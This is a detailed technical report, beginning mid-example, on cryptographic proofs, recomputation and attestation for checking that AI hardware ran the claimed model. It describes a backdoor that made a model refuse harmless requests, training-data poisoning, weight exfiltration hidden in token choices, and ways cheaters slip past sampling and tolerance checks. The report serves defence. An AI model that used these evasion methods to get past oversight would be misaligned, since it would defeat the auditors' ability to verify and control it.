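2. The verifier checks that this gives 14 in total for *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which it does, since 3 + 11 = 14. The verifier then picks a random value, say *x* = 5, for which the result is 43.
3. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, *y*) adds up to 43 over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and sends 23*y* + 10.
4. The verifier checks that 10 + 33 = 43 and picks another random value, say *y* = 7, which gives 171.
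5. The verifier calculates *g*(5, 7) directly. It is also 171, so the verifier accepts the sum.

A prover who claimed the total was 15 would have to send a false expression in the first step, such as 9*x* + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at the verifier's random *x*. The prover must then defend another false total in the next round, and eventually the verifier detects the error through its own calculation. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a trillion terms takes only 40 rounds.

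Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the protocol can reduce a statement about a layer's output to statements about its weights and inputs, each at one random point. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the prover and verifier can work backwards through the model to the user's prompt, which the verifier already has.

Some steps in a model, such as the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions, are not sums of products. The prover handles these steps by showing that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table, a check called a lookup. In *Sable*, a paper on a proof system for language models, Solberg (2026) counts about 700 billion lookups for a model with 32 billion parameters processing a text of 16,384 tokens.

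The verifier must also check that the prover used the right weights. Before serving any requests, the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights. At the end of the proof, the prover reveals a few randomly chosen entries from an encoded copy of the weights, and the verifier checks them against the commitment. The encoding spreads any change to the weights over many entries, so checking a few is enough to detect it.

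In practice, the verifier doesn't need to be online. The prover takes each "random" number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so it can't know the number before fixing the message that the number will test. This turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later. A zero-knowledge proof also adds random masks so that the file reveals nothing about the weights. Sable leaves out these masks, and Solberg warns that it would reveal a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

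### What a proof costs

Until recently, proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more. It cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took around 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. On ordinary processors, proofs are slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a calculation on 16 tokens took 104 to 526 seconds, depending on the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, but proving the attention step took more than 128 gigabytes of memory when the layer was only 512 numbers wide.

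FlashProve, announced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is much faster. On a single H100 GPU, it proved about 110 tokens a second from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one other system had already proved output from Maverick, but it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds, though the two systems may have used different hardware.

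Proving is still slow. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is about 71 to 93 times the serving system's prefill time, the time the model takes to read a whole text at once. The provider also has to commit to the model's weights before it can prove anything. This takes about 39 minutes per model and then covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

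Solberg reports a ratio of 41 to 50 for Sable, but measured it against a different serving system, so the two figures are not directly comparable. On one workstation GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. A company serving millions of requests a day would be unlikely to prove them all at that price, but it could prove a random sample, chosen after sending the answers. At 70 times the normal cost, proving one answer in 100 would add about 70% to the computing bill.

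Proofs also arrive late. FlashProve reaches full speed when it handles 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together, and a batch that size takes nearly four minutes. An auditor can later use the proof to expose a false answer, but the user may already have acted on that answer.

Proofs also differ in what they cover. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random token selection, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if it were complete. Sable covers all of these.

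Despite the overhead, a proof gives an auditor assurance that no check on the suspect machine can. If the provider proves its public answers against the same commitment as the model the auditor tested, it can't serve the public a different model. The proof also holds against an attacker who controls the entire server. For example, Amgain and colleagues divided a language-model backdoor between altered weights and an altered accelerator. The accelerator made the model refuse harmless requests. Those refusals did not follow from the weights alone, so proofs of them would have failed.

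### The integer problem

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while most AI models run on floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after each step. Because of this rounding, the result of an addition can depend on the order of the terms. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. The order a GPU uses depends on the software and on how many requests it handles together. The same model can therefore give slightly different results for the same prompt, and a small difference may change which token it outputs.

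Sable and FlashProve avoid this by defining an integer version of the model in which every step has exactly one correct result. The designers also have to keep every sum below the prime number that the proof uses. Otherwise, a sum could wrap round to a small number, like a clock passing 12, and a prover could pass off a wrong result as correct.

The integer version differs slightly from the original model. Solberg found that Sable's version chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Sable's integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Many of these disagreements may be near ties between equally good words, but an auditor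 who tested only the original model has not tested the model that the proofs cover.

A provider could serve the integer version to the public, as Solberg proposes, and accept some loss of accuracy. If it serves the floating-point model, the two versions will sometimes give different outputs, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof. Song adds that these failures can leak information, because whether a proof fails depends on private values inside the model. Even if only one honest answer in a million failed, an attacker who sent about a million requests could begin to learn something from the failures.

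### Checking the model that really runs

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, leaves the floating-point model unchanged. While the model runs, the serving software records the inputs and outputs of each major calculation. The provider commits to this record with a hash, which then determines a random sample of calculations to prove.

For each calculation, the proof computes the exact result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output differs from it by no more than an error limit. The limit depends on the type of calculation and the numbers involved. It can stay small because each check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer. When Song secretly reduced a small model's weights to 8 bits, the largest errors were typically 55 to 312 times the limit.

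Song found no false alarms in 392,928 calculations by two small models on sound hardware, but this depended on using the right settings. With a default PyTorch option on, two kinds of calculation in one of the models exceeded the limit on a sound GPU in 2,268 of 3,024 cases, by up to 31 times. Switching the option off, together with a related change, slowed the model by only 1.2% to 2.7%.

By default, FlashProve-Next guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is

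(1/2)^105 = 2^−105

The full proof takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. It needs this many because a dishonest provider can retry in private until the hash happens to select only correct calculations. Even after 2^64 attempts, the provider's chance of success would be at most 2^−41, less than one in a trillion. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving.

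These thresholds work for detecting a provider that might run a cheaper model to save money, since almost every calculation would be wrong. They work poorly for detecting hardware sabotage, which may change very little of the computation. If a chip altered one ten-thousandth of the computation, 105 random samples would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Song explicitly says the system does not aim to address small changes to the output.

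FlashProve-Next is also still slow. Its first full proof took 3,878 seconds on a desktop graphics card, for a reply that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters had computed in 3.84 seconds. A later version took 570 seconds, but it ran on a more powerful card, used about half as many samples, and gave a weaker guarantee.

### Opening a few entries of the trace

Anchuri and colleagues proposed a much cheaper method in March 2026. The server commits to its trace, the complete list of values that the model computed for a request. The verifier picks one value at random from the output layer and asks for it, along with all the values in the previous layer that feed into it. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between value *i* in the earlier layer and value *j* in the later one, the verifier checks that

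*a*ⱼ = *φ*(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

where *φ* is the layer's activation function. The verifier then picks one of the earlier values at random and checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input.

The team chose to check a path from the output back to the input. Such a path always includes the later layers and ends at the prompt, which the server can't change. They had first considered checking values at random from anywhere in the model, but when they compared different models, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the later layers, so a check on an early layer would probably miss them.

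Committing to a trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking it took 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. The method is faster because it gives up most of the certainty of a full proof. It assumes that if two models give very different answers, their traces must also differ in many places, and the team's experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B supported this. The formal security argument covers only a server that swaps in a substantially different model. For other kinds of cheating, the evidence is that the team tried several ways to forge a trace and all failed. The opened values also reveal part of the model.

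A compromised chip can run the correct model and still tamper with its computation. Suppose it changes a single value in a layer of 4,096 and computes everything after that correctly. Only the check on that value would fail, and a random path would reach it roughly once in 4,096 attempts, so the verifier would need more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Opening traces is therefore a reasonable way to catch a provider that regularly swaps models, but it would probably miss a rare and precise hardware attack.

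### Proofs of training

A proof of training could show that the accelerators made exactly the updates the training program specified, which audits of the finished weights do not establish. It would expose both sabotage and the accidental errors that can corrupt a model's weights without any visible sign.

So far, researchers have produced such proofs mainly for small models and limited forms of fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In its smaller setting, each step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop.

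No one appears to have published a proof of a large language model's full training. At roughly the 70 times overhead of FlashProve, proving a three-month training run on the same machines would take more than 17 years. Anchuri and colleagues argue that slower proofs are more acceptable for training than for everyday use, because training happens rarely. But a developer who has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to pay many times that for a proof. The integer problem is also worse for training, because training with integers would produce a different model.

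Even a complete proof of training would not show that the data was harmless. If someone had added poisoned documents to the dataset before the developer committed to it, the proof would correctly show that the model had learned from them.

### What a valid proof leaves out

The same limit applies to proofs of individual answers. They show that an answer follows from the committed weights, but not that those weights are free of backdoors or make a good model. An auditor still has to examine the model and check that the commitment matches the weights they examined. In Sable, anyone can check the match for an open model by recalculating the commitment. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so an auditor would need the provider's cooperation. If a compromised machine altered the weights before the provider committed to them, every later proof would certify the altered version.

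A proof also can't show that the chip kept the weights secret. Zero knowledge limits only what the proof itself reveals, and the machine that creates the proof has access to everything.

A proof also cannot make a chip produce output. A sabotaged chip could stop working at a critical moment, or fail only for certain customers. The auditor would notice the missing outputs or proofs, but might not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary breakdown.

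Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. The proofs would cover only the answers that the provider submits, so to rule out unapproved models, regulators would also have to account for the rest of the chips' computing time.

### The verifier's own hardware

An attacker who compromises the verifier's computer can make it accept a false proof, but this computer can be much simpler than the one it checks. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby et al., 2016) considers a buyer who trusts only an old chip factory but wants the speed of a modern chip. In the paper's design, an untrusted modern chip does the computation and proves each result, and a trusted chip made with 1990s technology checks the proofs.

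Using two chips is worthwhile only if together they perform better than the old chip would alone. In simulations, they did for some computations, including a variant of the Fourier transform and a step in elliptic-curve cryptography. The team did not manufacture the chips or test a neural network.

The gap between the two chips can be much larger for AI. Pogorelec reports that checking a FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread and needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights. A processor ten times slower would take about three and a half minutes, which is acceptable for an audit. An auditor could also check the same proof on several computers from different makers, so an attacker would have to compromise all of them.

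The auditor also has to trust the checking program. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure and to write a slow reference verifier. A faster C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, agreed with the reference on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

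## Can repeating the work on other hardware expose tampering?

An auditor with a second machine that can run the model can check the first machine without a proof, by repeating some of its work and comparing the results. Wheeler's second compiler does much the same for software. The second machine can have faults too, as long as it does not go wrong in the same way as the first.

### Commit, sample, repeat

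The provider keeps a record of each request, the answer and the settings that produced it, and sends the auditor a commitment to each record, such as a hash. The auditor then picks some records at random, asks for their contents, checks these against the commitments and repeats the calculations on hardware they trust more. The provider has to commit before the auditor picks the sample, because a provider who knew the sample in advance could take care with only those answers, and one who had not committed could correct a record before handing it over.

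The records also have to match what users received. A compromised server could send a user a false answer and commit to the correct one in its records. To rule that out, the auditor needs copies of answers from users, or a separate device that records what leaves the server.

Suppose the auditor repeats each answer with probability *p*, and repeating a tampered answer always exposes it. If an attacker tampers with *m* answers, the chance of catching at least one is

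1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

When *p* is 1%, the auditor has a 1% chance of catching an attacker who tampers with one answer, a 63% chance with 100, and a 95% chance with 300.

Repeating a random sample of real requests on other hardware works much better than sending test prompts, because real requests will include a hidden trigger if attackers use it often enough. The number of checks also doesn't have to grow with the service. If one answer in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer, whether the service gives a million answers a day or a billion.

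Whether this deters an attacker depends on what they stand to gain. If one false answer is worth *g* to them and being caught costs them *L*, cheating once doesn't pay when

*p* × *L* > *g*

If an auditor rechecks 1% of answers, deterrence works only when a cheater would lose more than 100 times the gain from a false answer if caught. It is easy to set a large enough penalty for a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, because the company saves a fraction of a cent per answer and has to cheat millions of times. An attacker who needs only one false answer, such as a weak line of code in a bank's login system, is much harder to deter, because the recheck misses that answer 99 times out of 100. If a foreign agency altered the chips without their owner's knowledge, a penalty for the owner will not deter the agency.

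A repeated calculation, like a proof, may come too late to prevent harm. For a few critical decisions, an operator can instead run every request on two machines and hold the answer until the results match. This raises *p* to 100%, but it delays the answer and takes at least twice the computing.

Random checks have already been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with text generated on computers that the developers did not control. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid work and faced penalties for invalid work, and they could not tell which batches the developers would check. Checking a batch was up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a verifier can process all the tokens of a finished text together, while a model has to generate them one at a time.

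### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that are working properly often give different answers to the same request. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with random token selection turned off, and produced 80 different texts. The differences come from the same rounding that causes problems for proof systems. Once rounding changes one word, everything after that word can change too.

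In a June 2026 paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, explains where the differences arise. According to Cankaya, part of the order of addition is fixed in the silicon. The A100's matrix circuits, for example, add eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations of chip group them differently. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials in different ways.

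Software determines the rest of the order. It cuts large matrices into tiles, and the tiling depends on the matrices' shape, which changes with the number of requests the server handles together. The content of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests.

When Cankaya kept the chip model, the software, the way the work was divided and the batch size the same, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards. The only unpredictable results came from programs that use atomic additions, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Atomic additions have become rare in software for running language models.

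### Checks that tolerate rounding

A verifier can allow for these differences by measuring how large they get on honest machines and flagging only larger ones. The verifier feeds the provider's whole text through their own copy of the model and compares the two runs position by position, so that one early difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and their positions, compressed into 258 bytes. The method uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. The verifier recomputes the values and rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

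In the team's experiments, that limit separated honest runs from tampered ones without error and with a comfortable margin. Honest runs on two types of GPU, with three programs for the attention step, produced at most 28 mismatches. There were at least 67 when the provider secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as to always praise tacos, and at least 125 when it used a different model. But these are fairly crude forms of cheating, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning or small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

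TOPLOC has a more basic weakness against a compromised machine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that matching activations show that a text is consistent with a run of the model, but not that the model generated it. A compromised server could produce any text, run the model over it and submit the correct activations.

DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs pick tokens by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

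*ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature (a setting that controls how varied the text is) and *g*ᵢ is the random number. Computers generate such numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, they picked the same token more than 98% of the time.

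When the provider's word differs from the word with the verifier's highest total, the verifier measures the gap between its totals for the two words. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "safe", 7.30 for "secure" and 4.10 for "weak". If the provider's text has "secure", the gap is 0.01 and rounding could explain it. If it has "weak", the gap is 3.21 and something other than rounding almost certainly caused it.

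Karvonen and colleagues averaged these gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from one whose weights had been cut to 4 bits. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's cached values in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Mixing hardware made the check less sensitive. When the team accepted results from both A100 and H200 GPUs, differences between honest runs of one 30-billion-parameter model varied so widely that the average no longer reliably revealed two small faults: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. A few thousand tokens were enough to find both faults when the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU.

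An average is also a poor way to detect sabotage, because one altered token barely changes it when thousands of others are normal. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps were better at detecting the rare bug, and an auditor worried about a compromised chip should probably examine the largest gaps one by one.

Even then, an attacker can choose between tokens that are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues studied an attacker who uses these choices to smuggle a model's weights out in ordinary answers. Their checks slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200. The remaining choices should be of little use for changing an answer's meaning, since the honest model might well have picked the same tokens. But an attacker could still change a close yes-or-no decision, where one token is the whole answer.

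### Exact agreement

Cankaya's alternative is to remove the differences altogether. The provider has to avoid atomic additions and record five things:

- the model of accelerator
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the provider divided the work among chips
- the version of every piece of software involved
- how many requests the server handled together at each step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number. A verifier who has this information and the same type of chip can reproduce the provider's values exactly, without slowing the provider down.

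A verifier without the same type of chip can imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and copies every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, it predicted about 71 million intermediate values without error. It also matched a full pass through the model on an A100. It failed in one case, a text of 100 tokens on an H100, because NVIDIA's library switched to a proprietary program that the emulator did not cover. There, 37.9% of the values differed in one step of the calculation.

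The emulator is a proof of concept and has only been tried on NVIDIA chips. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, a design most leading models use, although Cankaya found that they need no new kind of arithmetic. It also doesn't cover training, where atomic additions are more common, though developers can avoid using them.

Emulation is slow, but checking only a sample makes it practical. Cankaya estimates that repeating the computation for 3,200 texts a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of emulation. A sample of that size has a 96% chance of including at least one false record if one in 1,000 records is false.

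Exact comparison is the better test of integrity, because a saboteur can't hide changes within an accepted margin of error. But a result also fails the test if a worn chip flips one bit or an honest provider recorded the wrong software version. Repeating the calculation on several more machines will show which result was wrong, but not whether an attacker or an accident caused the error.

### Fine-tuning in blocks

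Training is harder to repeat than a single answer because each step depends on all the earlier ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AFTUNE, a system that divides the work into pieces. AFTUNE is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see.

AFTUNE divides the job into blocks on a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. A block might cover four layers and three steps. The company stores the values at the edges of each block and sends hashes of them to the customer. Later, the customer chooses some blocks, and a trusted execution environment on one of the company's processors recalculates them and reports whether the results match. If the environment works as designed, the company cannot read or tamper with it. A block fits in the environment's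 protected memory, which is often too small for a whole model. Each block must end with the values its neighbours start from, so if every block passed, the whole job would be correct.

Customers will check only a sample, and the formula for single answers applies here too. A model with 32 layers and 3,000 training steps has 8,000 blocks of this size. If an attacker corrupts one of them, a customer who checks 80 has a 1% chance of finding it.

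The comparison also allows for small differences, because the secure processor and the GPU round differently. In principle, an attacker could add an error to every block that is small enough to pass each check. The errors could accumulate, since each check starts from values that already contain the earlier ones. AFTUNE also depends on the secure processor. Jin and colleagues assume that an attacker may control everything outside it, but exclude attacks on the processor itself.

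### Settling a dispute between two providers

A customer without a powerful machine can hire two providers to do the same job. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and the customer has to find out which. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that requires very little computing from the referee, who can be the customer.

Both providers start from the same weights, so if their results differ, there must be a first point at which they diverged. Suppose they disagree after 10,000 training steps. Each sends the referee hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps. The providers rerun those steps and send a hash for each one, which identifies the first disputed step. They then send hashes for every operation within that step. The referee finds the first operation for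 which the two agree on the inputs but not on the output, and carries it out to see who was right.

Running a single operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. The providers have to repeat only about 1% of the training during the dispute, but storing 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes.

Verde needs honest providers' results to match exactly, because otherwise rounding differences alone would start disputes. Its library, RepOps, performs additions in the same order on every GPU it supports. RepOps made a small Llama model about 60% slower on an A100. At that speed, two providers together use a little over three times the computing time of a single run without RepOps, which is far less than a proof would take.

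When two providers run the same job, the customer gets the right result if at least one of them is honest. Unlike random checks, repeating the work covers the entire job, so it would catch even one corrupted step. But if both providers return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it.

### When both machines share a flaw

Two unrelated providers could still return the same wrong result if they bought the same chip. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of containing a trojan. If these chances are independent, both machines contain one in 1 case out of 10,000. If a tenth of the trojans are in a design that the machines share, both contain one in about 1 case out of 1,000. The shared trojan would also probably react to the same input in the same way, so the two results would match.

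What a comparison can expose therefore depends on what differs between the machines.

| What differs | Tampering that a comparison can expose | What the machines may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual machine | Random faults, flipped bits, changes to one server | Chip design, factory, firmware and software |
| Compiler, libraries and firmware | Altered code in one version of them | The chip |
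| Factory | Changes made during fabrication at one site | Chip design, firmware and software |
| Chip designer | A trojan in one company's design | Factory, design tools, bought-in circuit blocks |

Buying chips from two designers does not make the hardware fully independent. For example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading AI chips for both NVIDIA and AMD. Many server makers have also used the same firmware for their management controllers, so two servers with different accelerators may share a weakness in that firmware.

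Using different chips also makes it harder to compare results exactly. In Cankaya's tests, the H100 and H200 gave identical results, as did two versions of the A100, but the A100's results differed from the H100's. Chips with the most similar arithmetic circuits are the easiest to compare, and they are also the most likely to share a trojan.

The auditor can accept small numerical differences between chips and use a tolerant check such as DiFR, though this makes the check less sensitive. RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions, avoids these differences but is written for NVIDIA GPUs. Emulation is the most promising option because it gives an exact comparison on a processor from another company. It isn't fully independent of NVIDIA's hardware, because Cankaya built parts of the emulator by recording what real NVIDIA chips returned. A flaw in those chips could have been copied into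 the emulator, although anyone can compare the recorded values with the mathematically correct ones.

Engineers have little practical experience of defending against trojans by repeating work on other hardware. Aircraft and railway systems have long compared the results of redundant computers, but mostly to catch accidental faults. SAFER PATH is a research design meant to run programs safely on processors that may contain trojans. It relies on the processors being different, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip.

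### Verification between rivals

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, describes the most ambitious plan for repeating work on other hardware. It is meant for governments that do not trust each other's chips at all. In the scenario it considers, countries such as the US and China would agree to limit how they develop and use AI. The country that owns the data centre is the prover, and its rival is the verifier. The system is designed to attach to existing servers, whereas flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would build the monitoring into future AI hardware.

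It works as follows:

1. Network taps on the cables into and out of a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred accelerators, copy all the traffic and hash it. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the traffic itself and a list of the work that it claims explains it.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the matching data.
3. The prover sends the data to a sealed room in its own data centre. The room holds at least three small computer clusters from separate suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
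4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and tests whether the work complied with the agreement.
5. If all the clusters agree, a very short result leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The verifier's devices handle the prover's secrets, so the prover needs to know that they aren't leaking anything. Glass splitters in the fibre-optic cables give the prover a copy of everything the devices send. The prover can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the devices sent nothing else.

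Each side also needs fast hardware to repeat the work, and may have no fast chips it trusts. The draft therefore pairs a simple trusted device with an ordinary AI accelerator. The simple device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised accelerator can't copy it. The simple device then compares the two answers. This does not help if the accelerator and the prover's chips contain the same trojan, because the accelerator would produce the same false answer without copying it.

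Repeating the declared work can't show whether the servers also did undeclared work, so the draft adds two more checks. One, resource accounting, compares what the servers could have done with what the prover says they did. If the declared work would have kept them busy for only 60% of the time, the prover has to explain the other 40%.

Memory wiping removes anything hidden in the servers. The verifier fills all their memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it against a deadline. A server that had kept a secret model would lack room for some of the data and have to fetch it from elsewhere. Reading from a server's own memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds. Wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours.

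### How much of it exists

Some of the components are ordinary commercial products. Fibre splitters are cheap and common, and Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers have built fast hashing circuits and a network switch that removes hidden signals from traffic. Cankaya's emulator shows that exact recomputation is possible for a small model. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early experiments with memory wiping.

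Nobody has yet built the traffic-cleaning device in the simple, fixed-function form that the draft calls for, or tested the taps' cross-checking against serious attackers. Unless someone physically disconnects the servers, memory wiping also needs a timing check over a network that can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this is possible. The work on resource accounting was unpublished when the draft appeared. Nobody has put the whole system together, so its targets of installation within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, are untested.

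### Does it work without a mutually trusted chip?

The draft's central claim, that no chip has to be trusted by both sides, is right, because a false result would have to get past every cluster, including the one the deceived side built for itself. But each side still has to trust its own chips. The draft assumes that a country will not trust any chip it did not make and assemble itself, and few countries can make even moderately advanced chips. The simple devices that compare the results could use old technology, which helps, but a country without any chip factory would have to rely on an ally.

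Both sides must also be able to inspect and trust the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the servers. These contain no digital logic, so they are far easier to check than a processor. Guards, cameras and sensors have to watch the equipment for as long as it is in use because, according to the draft, seals alone are unlikely to stop a capable government.

Requiring all the clusters to agree could also let a prover that is about to be caught keep the incriminating result from leaving the room by making its own cluster disagree. The verifier would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a stray bit flip. The draft says the two sides should agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, but does not specify a procedure.

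The system also covers only the servers behind the taps, so every check at the declared site can pass even if a government runs a secret data centre elsewhere. The two sides would need a reliable count of each other's AI chips before starting, and the draft does not provide one.

An ordinary company that fears a compromised chip has an easier task. It controls its own building and wants to find the truth, so it doesn't need the sealed room or the guards from rival countries. It can record its traffic outside the server, repeat a random sample on hardware from another designer, and run its few most critical requests twice before acting on them.

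## Does secure hardware that reports on itself close the gap?

Proofs take far more computing than the work they check, and repeating calculations takes a second machine. Chip makers offer a method that needs fewer resources. They build a secret key into each chip, in a part the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and the chip uses the key to sign reports about the code it is running. This gives the auditor one of the things the circularity argument assumes they lack, a secret hidden from the suspect machine. It helps only while the secret stays hidden and the rest of the chip is sound.

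### One exchange with a server

A root of trust is the component that the auditor assumes is correct and that the other checks start from. In a processor or GPU, it is usually a small circuit with a short program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. When the machine starts, this program hashes the next piece of firmware before running it. That firmware hashes the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. This process, called measured boot, records what ran but, unlike Secure Boot, does not block anything.

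The chip combines the hashes into one value, the measurement. In simplified form, each step calculates

*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *h*ᵢ)

where *H* is a hash function, *h*ᵢ is the hash of the *i*th piece of code, *m*₀ is zero and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Suppose an attacker has replaced the second piece of firmware. The first piece is intact and records the replacement's hash before starting it, so *m*₂ and every later value will differ from the published ones. The malicious code can add more hashes to the record, but it can't steer the record back to the published value, because that would mean finding an input that produces one particular hash.

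With this record in place, an auditor can check the machine from a distance, which is called remote attestation. Every step depends on an assumption:

1. The auditor sends the device a fresh random number. This prevents the device from replaying an old report, provided nobody could have predicted the number.
2. The device signs the number and its measurement with its private key. The auditor assumes that nobody has copied the key out of the chip, and that the chip signs the measurement it really recorded.
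3. The auditor checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the device's key up to the manufacturer's. The auditor assumes that the manufacturer certified only genuine chips, kept its own keys safe and withdraws the certificates of keys that leak.
4. The auditor compares the measurement with the value published for that firmware and software. The auditor assumes that someone trustworthy has examined the published version.

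Apple has done more than most companies to address the last assumption. According to Unmitigated Risk's blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute service in a public log, and users' devices connect only to a server whose measurement matches the log. Apple therefore can't quietly run a special build for one customer, although outsiders still have to find any flaws in the builds it logs.

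Companies also use attestation to decide which servers can decrypt a model's weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design where the weights stay encrypted until the server passes attestation. Software on the server collects signed reports from the processor and GPU and sends them to a key server, which has an attestation service compare them with known good values. If they match, the key server releases the key, and the server decrypts the model inside protected memory. For specialised hardware, the attestation service can delegate the check to the chip's vendor, so a customer may rely on NVIDIA both to make the GPU and to check its report.

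### What a valid report shows

If all the assumptions hold, a valid report shows that a chip with a genuine key signed it after the auditor sent the random number, and that the firmware and software the chip measured matched the published versions. This helps against firmware implants, the most worrying deliberate attack on AI hardware, because an implant usually changes stored code. But a report covers only what the chip measures, and a report from the main processor normally omits the firmware in the server's management controller.

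A valid report does not show that the circuit is correct. The chip measures code, and a chip with a trojan can run the same code as a clean one. Both would then send the same measurement, signed with genuine keys. An auditor who suspects the chip cannot treat the signature as independent evidence, because that chip produced it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of AMD's security technologies, points out that the report does not show that the code is correct either.

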